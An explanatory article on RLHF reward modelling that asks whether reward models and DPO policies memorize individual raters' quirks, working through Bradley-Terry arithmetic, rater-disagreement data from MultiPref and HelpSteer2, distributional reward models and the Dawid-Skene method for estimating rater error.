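# Do models memorize individual raters' quirks from human preference data?

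## How raters' choices become a reward model, and what counts as a quirk

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a chat model on people's judgments of its responses. A developer hires raters to read two or more responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns from those choices to score responses, and the developer then trains the chat model to produce responses that score highly. The method took hold because people can recognize a good answer far more easily than they can write one, and because nobody knows how to write a formula for helpfulness.

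Raters disagree, make mistakes and have their own habits. Developers usually pool their choices and leave the raters' names out of training. A model trained on the pool might learn what the raters have in common, which is what the developer wants. It might also fit the peculiarities of individual raters, so that an assistant with millions of users follows a single contractor's taste on some topics. Which of these happens depends partly on the training loss and partly on which raters judged which examples.

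### From a choice to a score

A preference pair is one prompt with two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected such pairs for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors each ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, all from one person. The reward model's training set covered about 33,000 prompts.

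A rater's label means only that the chosen response was better than the alternative. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that both may be wrong. Many interfaces also ask how strongly the rater prefers one response, on a five- or eight-point scale, but most developers keep only which response the rater preferred. Meta used the strength of preference to train Llama 2 but, Lambert notes, dropped it for Llama 3 when the gains shrank.

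A reward model is usually a language model whose final layer outputs a single number instead of predicting the next word. It takes a prompt and one response as input, and the number is its score for that response. The input normally does not identify the rater. If two raters see the same pair of responses and choose differently, the model receives contradictory targets for identical text but can give each response only one score.

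The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) explain that for a pool of raters, the randomness comes from which rater is asked. A probability of 2/3 then means that two in three raters would choose A, though each rater may be consistent.

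Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the recorded choice. The loss is 0.69 when the two responses have equal scores, 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 lower. Lambert reports that most preference tuning still uses this model.

The finished reward model stands in for the raters. In the InstructGPT set-up, the chat model, or policy, responds to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) shifts the policy towards responses that score higher. A penalty grows as the policy's word probabilities move away from their starting values, as measured by the KL divergence, which is a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. The penalty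 is included because the scores only approximate the raters' judgments. Past some point, further gains in score make the responses worse by human judgment, an effect known as reward over-optimization. An error in the reward model therefore matters more if training can shift the policy towards responses that score higher because of that error.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for a separate reward model. It showed that the scores can be recovered from the policy that best trades score against the KL penalty, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one response's score is subtracted from the other's. Direct preference optimization (DPO) therefore scores a response as β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the starting model, where β sets the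 strength of the penalty. The same Bradley–Terry loss then trains the policy directly on preference pairs. A DPO policy thus contains an implicit reward model, which can memorize a rater's choices just as an explicit one can.

### Two votes to one, and one vote alone

Suppose three raters judge the same pair and two of them choose A. If p is the model's probability of A, the total loss is −2 ln p − ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to the score difference d is 3p − 2, which is zero at p = 2/3, where d is ln 2, or about 0.69. Pushing the scores further apart raises the total loss, from 1.91 at the best fit to 3.15 at a difference of 3, because the model then gives the one vote for B a very low probability.

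Most real data have no dissenting vote. Ouyang and colleagues say that only one contractor labeled most comparisons, for reasons of cost. With a single vote for A, the loss is −ln p, which keeps falling as the difference grows: 0.69 at zero, 0.31 at 1, 0.05 at 3 and 0.007 at 5. No finite difference minimizes it. If the whole pool of raters would have split two to one for A, there is a one in three chance that the recorded vote is for B, and the loss then keeps falling as the model becomes more certain of B. Nothing in the data set distinguishes this pair from one on which all raters would agree.

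A few more votes help only modestly. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note that a true preference of 0.8 can look like 1 in a small sample. With three raters, all three would choose the preferred response about half the time, since 0.8 cubed is 0.51.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, show how a single comparison can mislead a policy. In their example, three options have true scores of 1, 0 and 0, and simulated raters compare the first option with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. The 1,000 comparisons give a good estimate of the score difference between the first two. The single comparison favors the first option with probability 0.73 and the third with probability 0.27, and in either case the best-fitting difference is infinite. So about a quarter of the time the third option gets the highest score, and a policy that maximizes the scores will choose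 it. Their remedy gradually replaces the hard labels with the model's own probabilities, so that pairs with few comparisons count for less.

Each option in that example has its own independent score, but a language model computes all its scores from shared parameters. Suppose 3,000 different pairs are each judged once, the pairs are alike in every respect the model can detect, and the pool of raters splits two to one on all of them. About 1,000 votes go against the other 2,000, and the best fit is again a score difference of about 0.69. Although each pair has only one vote, the opposing votes on other pairs limit the difference the model learns for it. This works only as long as the model treats the pairs as alike. No two pairs have the same wording, so a model flexible enough to respond to each one separately can fit all 3,000 votes with near certainty, including the minority votes.

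How closely a reward model fits its raters' individual choices depends partly on when training stops. According to Lambert, developers usually train for a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting. But when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs from their rankings into one data set, the reward model overfitted even within a single pass, because each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs. They prevented this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together in one step. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that reward models in practice stop short of the infinite scores that would minimise the loss, and that this underfitting protects the policy.

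DPO lacks that protection. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) proved for a simplified case, in which no response appears in more than one pair, that the implicit score differences grow to infinity whatever the value of β. A stronger penalty slows this growth but doesn't limit it. They consider the case fairly realistic, because typical data have one or a few judgments per pair and the models have billions of parameters. A Chinese-to-English translation experiment in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) is consistent with this result. DPO models trained only on clear preferences gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 even to test pairs that were ties by construction. Adding ties to the training data brought the probabilities back towards 0.5. The experiment measured confidence and provides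 little evidence about whose choices the models had fitted.

### One prompt, four raters

Whether it is bad to fit a minority vote depends on why the rater cast it. For example, a prompt might ask, "How long should I boil an egg for a soft yolk?" Response A is "Six minutes, then cold water." Response B gives the same figure after three cheerful paragraphs about freshness, altitude and the choice of pan. The developer wants short answers to simple questions, but most of the rater pool would pick B, which makes B the consensus preference.

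Joel picks B because he sees length as a sign of effort, and most of the other raters would pick it too. This is a shared bias, a tendency that most raters have and that departs from what the developer wants.

Ines also means to pick B but clicks on A. If asked again tomorrow, she would choose B. Her vote is label noise, an error that would not recur.

A rater quirk is a reason for choosing between responses that one rater applies consistently over time and nobody else in the pool shares. For example, Tom rejects any response with an exclamation mark, so he picks A over B when only B contains one.

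Farah also picks A, because she cooks with the phone in one hand and wants the number. Her choice is as stable as Tom's, but other people share it and can give a reason that a developer might well want to respect, so it counts as a legitimate difference of taste.

Ines, Tom and Farah leave identical records. A second round of judging would expose Ines. It would not separate Tom from Farah, and I doubt

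 that any count of votes could do so alone, since the line between a quirk and a taste depends partly on what the developer is willing to honour. Records of this kind are common: InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on only about 73 percent of comparisons.

Conflicting tastes among raters can do harm even when the model doesn't fit any one rater's taste. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) simulated two raters judging cups of coffee, one who preferred it iced and one who preferred it hot, and pooled their choices without recording who had made them. The model trained on the pooled choices learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither rater likes. Similarly, when one simulated rater favoured short sentences and the other long ones, the trained language model produced many sentences of medium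 length. The pooled choices looked inconsistent even though each rater's choices were perfectly consistent. Dumoulin and colleagues separated the two coffee raters' preferences without knowing who had made each choice, but the same approach failed on the sentences.

### How a quirk could get in without a name attached

Pooling raters' choices normally dilutes one rater's quirk. Suppose Tom is one of 40 raters who each judge the same number of pairs in which the only difference that matters to anyone is an exclamation mark in one response. Tom always picks the plain response, while the other 39 raters split evenly. The plain response then wins 51.25 percent of the votes, and the best-fitting score difference is 0.05, which is close to zero. To fit Tom's choices in full, the model needs something in the data that indicates which choices are his.

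The reward model could store the single comparison, since the wording of each pair is unique and can serve as a key to the recorded answer. This is memorization in the plainest sense, meaning that the model predicts a training example correctly only because that example, or closely related data, was in the training set. The model can store Ines's slip this way as well as Tom's quirk, and neither need affect its scores for new prompts.

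A reward model could also learn a rater's quirks through the prompt. If raters write the prompts that they judge, their spelling, phrasing and favourite subjects can reveal who is judging, and a model could learn to penalize exclamation marks only after prompts that read like Tom's. Some data sets make this possible. OpenAI's contractors wrote many of the early InstructGPT prompts, though Ouyang and colleagues do not say whether the same person also ranked the responses. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) examined two data sets in which people judged responses within their own conversations. Lambert lists it as an open question whether the writer of a prompt should also be its judge, although the concern there is that people may reward a response for agreeing with them.

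One rater may also supply much of the data on a particular subject. Suppose Tom judges half of all the cooking prompts. On the exclamation-mark pairs among them, the plain response now wins 75 percent of the votes, and the best-fitting difference rises from 0.05 to 1.10. The model can learn Tom's quirk just by recognizing cooking prompts, without identifying Tom. The quirk then carries over to every new cooking prompt, so it could reach users. Ordinary working practice can concentrate the data in this way. OpenAI generally told its contractors to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge, which leaves specialized subjects to fewer people.

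A reward model can learn a shared bias without any of these routes. If 80 percent of raters pick the longer of two otherwise equal responses, the best-fitting reward difference is 1.39, regardless of rater or subject. The cue is in the response itself, so the model can apply it to new prompts and raters. Lambert names several biases that pass from preference data into finished models, including preferences for length, certain formatting, flattery and particular opening words. A reward model that has learned them may predict new raters' choices very well.

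Researchers have four main ways of finding out which of these things a model has learned:

- Held-out raters: train on some people's choices and test on those of people who contributed nothing to the training data.
- Swapped labels: reverse the label on a known share of pairs and see whether the model reproduces the false choices.
- Training with and without an example: compare the probability that models give to a recorded choice when the pair was in their training data and when it was not.
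- Supplying the rater's ID: tell the model who is judging and measure how much better it predicts that person's choices.

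## MultiPref and HelpSteer2: what raters disagree about

Knowing how much raters differ, and over what, helps in judging whether a reward model has picked up their quirks. Most preference data sets can't show this, because either only one person judged each pair or the publisher combined several judgments into a single label. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released the individual judgments behind two public data sets, with help from the data sets' creators.

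MultiPref, from the Allen Institute for AI, contains about 10,000 preference pairs with four raters each. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), a later paper that trains on the same data, two of the four hold a graduate degree in the relevant field and two are ordinary crowdworkers. Each rater picks a response or calls a tie, and says whether the better response is slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2, from Nvidia, contains about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. Its raters scored each response separately for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues subtracted one score from the other, counting a gap of one point as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

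On average, each rater contributed only a small share of either dataset. MultiPref's raters each judged about 225 pairs, roughly half a percent of all the judgments, and HelpSteer2's raters, about 1,000 people, each judged about 75. A quirk like Tom's would have little influence here unless the pairs he judged had something else in common.

### How often raters split

Zhang and colleagues count a pair of responses as diverging if raters disagreed about which was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This definition covers 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2.

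They also report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Two raters who chose by tossing coins would agree about half the time, so raw agreement overstates how much raters share a judgment. Kappa rescales agreement so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If two raters each choose the first response half the time and agree on 73 percent of pairs, kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.46.

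For labels that have an order, the usual choice is the quadratic weighted version:

κ = 1 − (average squared distance between two raters' labels) / (average squared distance expected by chance).

Kappa here weights each disagreement by the squared distance between the two ratings. On a five-step scale from "A significantly better" to "B significantly better", raters at opposite ends are four steps apart, so their disagreement counts 16 times as much as one between neighbouring steps. Kappa is 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, which means the average squared distance between two raters is 73 percent of what randomly shuffled labels would give in MultiPref and 61 percent in HelpSteer2.

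The gap between the two data sets doesn't show that their raters differ, because the tasks differ and a larger panel is more likely to contain a dissenter. If each rater independently sides with the popular response 90 percent of the time, a panel of three splits on 27 percent of pairs and a panel of four on 34 percent.

Cleaning the data also affects how much raters appear to disagree. Nvidia collected up to five judgments per response but kept only the three that agreed best, and it dropped raters who consistently disagreed with others. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that these steps and others raised kappa for the helpfulness scores from 0.465 to 0.706. These values describe scores for single responses, so they aren't directly comparable to 0.389, which describes preferences between two. Raters in the cleaned version mostly agree, partly because Nvidia removed the judgments that didn't fit.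 A filter like this would exclude Tom, but it would also exclude Farah, whose taste for short answers a developer might want to keep.

Low agreement between raters predates chatbots. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) reexamined a large set of summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues published in 2020. Its raters agreed with one another 72 percent of the time, and taking the most common answer of three raised this to 77 percent. The researchers themselves agreed on about 65 percent of the hardest comparisons and 80 percent of the easiest. After discussing the comparisons, they agreed on about 95 percent. Discussion seldom changes a person's taste that quickly, so some of the original disagreement probably came from details that one side had missed.

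### Taste, vague prompts and mistakes

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each data set and sorted the apparent causes of disagreement into ten categories. A pair can have more than one cause, so the shares add up to about 160 percent.

| Apparent cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
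| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Level of technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is capable of | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In one MultiPref example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response takes 356 words and includes a numbered list of factors, while the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. As in the boiled egg example, Joel and Farah would prefer different responses.

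Raters can also disagree because a prompt is underspecified. A HelpSteer2 user wrote, "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One response describes itself, in the first person, as a robust and scalable database. The other prints a command prompt and waits for input. Both readings are reasonable, and a rater who prefers the second needn't have any special taste in prose. Other sources of disagreement listed in *Beyond the Binary* include prompts with several correct answers and pairs of responses that merely paraphrase each other.

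The errors in the last row are mistakes in the responses that some raters missed or forgave. For example, one HelpSteer2 prompt asks for an efficient way to find a generator of a multiplicative group. One response names Pollard's rho algorithm and the other names the Sieve of Eratosthenes, but neither algorithm does this. A rater who doesn't know the mathematics has to choose on some other basis, such as which response sounds more confident.

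Zhang and colleagues conclude from this exercise that individual preferences cause most disagreements and rater error causes few. They estimate that over 75 percent of disagreements are influenced by things like length, complexity or how raters read a vague prompt. This is good evidence against treating every dissenting vote as noise, but weaker evidence about how much noise there is, because the researchers inferred each cause from the text. If Ines misclicks on a pair with one long and one short response, the split looks like a disagreement about length. Sorting the disagreements also required judgment. When three of the researchers classified 50 new pairs from each dataset, their kappas for agreement were 0.59 and 0.58.

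The categories describe pairs, so they don't show whether a given rater is consistent from one pair to the next. A true quirk wouldn't stand out either. Tom's aversion to exclamation marks would appear as one dissenting vote on each of some scattered pairs, and a reader looking for causes would most likely classify it as format or aesthetic taste.

Discarding the pairs that divide raters may make a reward model worse. Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models on 2,000 summary comparisons each. One used the pairs with the most agreement, one the pairs with the least, one a spread of agreement levels, and one a random sample. The model trained on the spread predicted new comparisons best, and the one trained on the least-agreed pairs did clearly worst. Gooding and Mansoor's explanation is that raters agree most readily when one response is obviously bad, and a model can learn to spot such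 responses from superficial cues.

### Decisive scores on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues then asked whether a reward model can distinguish pairs that raters disagree on from pairs they all agree on. On each data set, they fine-tuned two versions of Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Meta. One was trained on the majority label for each pair, and the other on every rater's label as a separate example. They tested both versions on about 500 unseen pairs.

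The figures below are average Bradley–Terry probabilities for whichever response the model scores higher.

| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters agree on a winner | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most raters call a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Raters diverge | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
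| Raters diverge, with significant preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |
| All test pairs | 0.762 | 0.647 | 0.725 | 0.688 |

On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels is slightly more confident on divided pairs than on agreed ones, and most confident where raters held strong, opposing views. Training on all labels lowers confidence throughout, but it still barely differs between agreed and divided pairs. On HelpSteer2, confidence is slightly lower on divided pairs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such models favor one side when raters disagree, and that a policy trained on the models' scores will learn to serve that side.

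The models had never seen these pairs or any votes on them, so the table can't show them repeating memorized votes. Their confidence must come from something that carries over to new text, such as a general tendency to favor longer or better formatted responses.

Majority labels also inflate a model's confidence. Suppose 75 percent of the pool prefers the longer of two responses, whatever the prompt. With three raters per pair, the majority picks the longer response 84 percent of the time. A model that learned only this pattern, and learned it perfectly, would predict 0.84, although the probability that an individual rater prefers the longer response is 0.75.

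The accuracy figures fit this account. Zhang and colleagues also measured how often each model predicts the individual raters' labels, and a well-calibrated model's accuracy should be about equal to its average probability. The model trained on all of MultiPref's labels gives an average probability of 0.647 and is right 64.8 percent of the time. The figures for the model trained on all of HelpSteer2's labels are 0.688 and 67.8 percent. The model trained on MultiPref's majority labels gives 0.762 but is right only 66.3 percent of the time, so the overconfidence appears mostly when training uses the majority vote. A model that had fitted thousands of single votes would usually be far too confident on new pairs even when trained on all labels.

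The models can't distinguish pairs that raters agree on from pairs that divide them. A model that can't distinguish them will give both kinds the same average confidence. This doesn't rule out memorization of the training pairs. The researchers chose the version of each model that did best during training, which guards against overfitting, and a test on new pairs can't detect a stored vote that affects only the pair it came from.

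### Scores with a spread

A single score per response can't show whether raters are indifferent between two responses or disagree about them. The Bradley–Terry probability should be 0.5 both when everyone finds the responses equally good and when half the raters strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B. A distributional reward model instead gives each response a range of scores, usually a normal distribution whose mean μ represents how much raters like the response overall and whose standard deviation σ represents how much they differ about it.

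In Zhang and colleagues' version, the difference between two responses' scores is normal too, with mean μ(A) − μ(B) and variance σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2ρσ(A)σ(B). The correlation ρ accounts for raters judging similar responses similarly, and during training it is higher for pairs that more raters called a tie. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and one above 1.5 as a significant preference for A. Differences below −0.5 count as preferences for B, with the same cutoffs in the negative direction. The area under the curve in each region is the predicted share of raters who would give that label. Training brings these predicted shares close to the actual shares, as measured by KL divergence.

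If two responses have equal means and the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5, the model predicts that 68 percent of raters will call a tie and almost none will have a significant preference. If the standard deviation is 2, the model predicts that 20 percent will call a tie, 23 percent will significantly prefer one response, and another 23 percent will significantly prefer the other.

To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues used each model to rank test pairs by predicted disagreement among raters. They scored the ranking by AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen pair that divided raters ranks above a randomly chosen pair they agreed on. For ordinary reward models, they treated a small difference between the two responses' scores as a prediction of disagreement. All of these models scored slightly below 0.5, the score for random guessing. This may be because the responses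 in divided pairs often differ conspicuously in length or format, which leads ordinary models to score them far apart.

The distributional model raised AUROC on MultiPref from 0.458 to 0.615 without losing accuracy. On HelpSteer2 it reached 0.582, and a variant that predicts how raters will spread their 1-to-5 scores reached 0.648, compared with 0.489 for the best ordinary model. At 0.615, the model still ranks a pair that raters agree on as more disputed than one they disagree on almost four times in ten, so a developer who used it to filter training data would discard many pairs on which raters agree.

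*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) introduced an earlier design that learns only from which response won, ignoring ties and the strength of the preference. Its loss depends on the difference in means divided by the combined spread, so for any one pair the model can double both the difference and the spread and fit equally well. The training data therefore don't constrain the spread well. In Zhang and colleagues' test, this design predicted MultiPref raters' choices only 53 percent of the time.

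It did better at detecting a cruder division. Siththaranjan and colleagues used data from the AI company Anthropic in which raters judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, but they didn't give the model the criterion for each pair. The text explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness pairs alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness pairs alone, and 0.53 for the mixture. The lower figure for the mixture showed that the model had detected the effect of something outside the text on the raters' choices.

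### Which consensus does a pooled model learn?

"What raters have in common" can mean more than one thing. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a model trained on pooled choices can settle on a response that most raters would reject in a direct comparison, even with unlimited data and no memorization.

Hidden context is anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity, the criterion the rater had in mind, or even the day of the week. When preference data has hidden context, a model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory that gives each response's average chance of winning against the others.

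Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and 60 percent of raters rank them A, B, C while 40 percent rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so its average win rate is 0.6. B wins only 40 percent of its comparisons with A, but every rater prefers it to C, so its average is 0.7. Pooled training therefore favours B, even though A is the consensus preference between the two.

With C's score set at 0, the best-fitting scores are about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B. The model then predicts that 58 percent of raters prefer B to A, when 40 percent do. Each response has a single score that must account for all three comparisons, and B's score rises because every rater preferred it to C. Without C in the data, a model fitted to the same raters' preferences favours A.

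A model can differ from most of its raters on a pair simply because of which other responses they saw. That is what happened with A and B, though someone who looked only at that pair might suspect that the model had fitted a minority's quirk. A test for memorization needs to allow for this effect.

Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60 percent rank B last, below C, B's average drops to 0.4 and A wins. There's no evidence that contractors do this, and they would need to know a lot about how the developer uses their answers.

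The theorem assumes that raters compare every possible pair equally often and that the model can give any score to any response. InstructGPT's rankings of four to nine responses come fairly close to the first condition for a given prompt. MultiPref is further from it because, by the count in *ResponseRank*, it has only about two pairs per prompt, and comparing even three responses in every combination takes three. The effect could also arise between kinds of response, since the model may treat all short answers as similar, for example, and compare them with several other kinds across different prompts.

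A choice also doesn't record how much is at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students apply to college, where 80 percent of users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid scheme for poorer students. Most choices therefore favor responses that don't mention the grants, and the model learns to leave the grants out. This saves the majority a little time but may greatly harm the minority. They show that no method using only anonymous choices can always identify the response with the highest average benefit.

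The way raters are asked also changes how much they appear to agree. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysian participants mark each of three responses as acceptable or not, with three participants per prompt. On 85 of 107 prompts (79 percent), at least two responses had majority support, which picking a single winner would have hidden. This is weaker evidence about Malaysia's cultural diversity than it might seem, because participants accepted 65 percent of all responses. If they had accepted that share at random, about 81 percent of prompts would have had at least two responses with majority support. The result does show that a forced choice can record one response as the loser when raters would have accepted either.

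### Raters who disagree with themselves

A rater's choice can reveal a quirk only if the rater would make the same choice again. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 collected each rater's judgment of a pair only once, so they can't show whether raters would repeat their choices, but some recent work is relevant to that question.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used a method from psychology called choice blindness. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After some of their choices, a new page showed the response they had picked, and they had to explain why they picked it. Four times per person, the page showed the other response instead. Participants failed to report the swap in 91 percent of these 200 trials, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

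This sounds as though people hardly know what they prefer, but the written reasons are more mixed. In 21 percent of trials the participant praised features of the wrong response, which is the striking case. In another 34.5 percent the reasons fitted the response they had originally chosen, so some memory of the choice had survived. In 35.5 percent they were too vague to tell, along the lines of "Good response. I like it". The page also displayed only one response, with nothing to compare it against. Someone who misses a swap might still make the same choice tomorrow, and Wu leaves that test to future work. So the 91 percent is a measure of how well people keep track of their choices and can't serve as an estimate of label noise. (Wu also trained reward models on deliberately swapped labels, an experiment that belongs with others of its kind.)

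Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that some labels express no preference at all. They draw on survey research going back to the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers to the same political question months apart. People answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish these "non-attitudes" from settled preferences and from preferences formed on the spot, which depend on whatever catches a person's attention. They accept that many comparisons between a good and a bad response probably rest on settled preferences, but they worry about harder questions, such as what counts as harmful or politically neutral.

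Ghafouri and colleagues' most memorable evidence comes from PRISM, a data set in which people rated responses in their own conversations. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions, which is hard to call a taste. The researchers examined 44 cases in which somebody had rated identical text at least 15 points apart, and classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences made up on the spot. They picked these cases for being inconsistent, so the counts don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

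PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, gives a better sense of how much one person's ratings vary. When the same person rated two wordings of the same prompt, the ratings were within 15 points of each other 71 percent of the time and more than 30 points apart 17 percent of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

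In the same paper, Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. The less consistent raters also tended to be more lenient. The more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, whereas random errors would push verdicts in both directions. They take this to mean that inconsistency biases the pooled result as well as adding noise.

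That reading calls for caution because the ceiling of the scale could create part of the link between consistency and severity. A person who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 has no room to be inconsistent by 15 points. Any smaller panel will also flip some close verdicts by chance. Finally, the data are ratings of prompts, which may behave differently from choices between two responses. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would give a better reward model.

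Raters' self-inconsistency helps in detecting memorization because it limits how accurately a model can predict their choices on new pairs. Suppose raters repeat their own choice 80 percent of the time when they see a pair again, and that their slips are independent. Then no model can correctly predict more than about 89 percent of their choices on new pairs, however well it has learned each rater's preferences. A model that predicts its training choices much more accurately than that has memorized slips as well as preferences.

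Some lapses may be correlated across raters, however. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stress or distress during the work may shift what raters reward, and that people who work under the same conditions may shift together. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and includes a plan for testing it, but has no data yet. If the hypothesis is right, adding more raters from the same workplace wouldn't average the shift away, and a reward model would learn it as a shared bias.

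## Dawid and Skene's anaesthetists: separating rater error from the answer

For many medical judgments, nobody has the right answers against which to measure raters' errors. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated each clinician's error rates using only the clinicians' conflicting judgments.

In Dawid and Skene's example, five anaesthetists graded the health of 45 patients before surgery on a scale of 1 to 4, working from a standard form. The first anaesthetist graded every form three times, several weeks apart, so each patient has seven grades. All seven are the same for only 16 patients. The first anaesthetist gave 13 patients different grades on different occasions, always one step apart.

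### A hidden grade and a table of errors

The model assumes that each patient has one true grade, which nobody observes. Each rater has an error table with a row for every true grade and a column for every grade the rater might give. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) refits the model to the same data and estimates that the first anaesthetist gives a true grade-1 patient a 1 with probability 0.86, a 2 with probability 0.10, and a 3 or a 4 with probability 0.02 each.

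A table shows which kinds of error a rater makes, which a single accuracy figure can't. Pullin and colleagues also analyze five dentists who looked for decay on X-rays. On 789 teeth, only the fifth dentist saw decay. The fitted tables show that the first four dentists recognize healthy teeth very well but often miss decay, while the fifth is better at finding decay than at recognizing healthy teeth.

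Write π(t) for the share of patients whose true grade is t, and C_j(t, y) for the probability that rater j gives grade y when the true grade is t. If raters err independently, the probability of all the grades one patient received is

P(grades) = sum over t of [ π(t) × product over raters j of C_j(t, y_j) ].

Anyone who knew the true grades could fill in the tables by counting, and anyone who knew the tables could work out the probable grades. Dawid and Skene knew neither, so they alternated between the two with a procedure called expectation-maximization (EM):

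1. Start with a guess at each patient's true grade, such as the share of votes for each grade.
2. Fill in the error tables by counting. A patient with a 0.7 probability of being grade 2 counts as 0.7 of a grade-2 patient. The average of these probabilities over all patients gives π.
3. Recompute each patient's probabilities from the new tables. For each possible true grade, multiply π(t) by the table entries for the grades the raters gave, then rescale the results to add up to 1.
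4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

No round makes the recorded grades less probable under the model than before, but the procedure can still stop at a fit that is better than similar fits without being the best overall.

The same arithmetic works for a pair of chatbot responses. Suppose one rater who is right 90 percent of the time says A is better, and two raters who are right 60 percent of the time say B is. If A and B were equally likely to be better before the votes, the first vote multiplies the odds for A by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and each of the others divides them by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The odds for A are then 9 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 4, so A is better with probability 0.8, even though most of the raters chose B. It would take six of the weaker raters to outweigh the first. In the next round of counting, the first rater gets credit for 0.8 of a right answer on this pair, and each of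 the others gets 0.2.

### Why three raters are enough and two are not

Patterns of agreement among raters show which ones are accurate. In the simplest case, each rater has a fixed probability a of being right, whatever the answer is. The rater's edge is defined as 2a − 1, which is 0 for a rater who guesses and 1 for a rater who is always right. If two raters err independently, twice their agreement rate minus 1 equals the product of their edges.

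Any pair of the three raters above would agree 58 percent of the time if it includes the accurate rater, and 52 percent otherwise. The products of their edges are therefore 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. The accurate rater's edge squared is 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so the edge is 0.8 and the accuracy is 0.9. The other two raters each have an accuracy of 0.6. Two raters would not be enough, because their single product can't determine two unknown edges. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* makes the same point about medical observers, using three radiologists as an example.

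Edges of −0.8, −0.2 and −0.2 give the same three products, so the data can't distinguish three raters who are usually right from three who are usually wrong if the true answers are also reversed. Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues (2004), in *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data*, rule out the reversed solution by assumption, for example by requiring a correct grade to be more probable than any particular wrong one.

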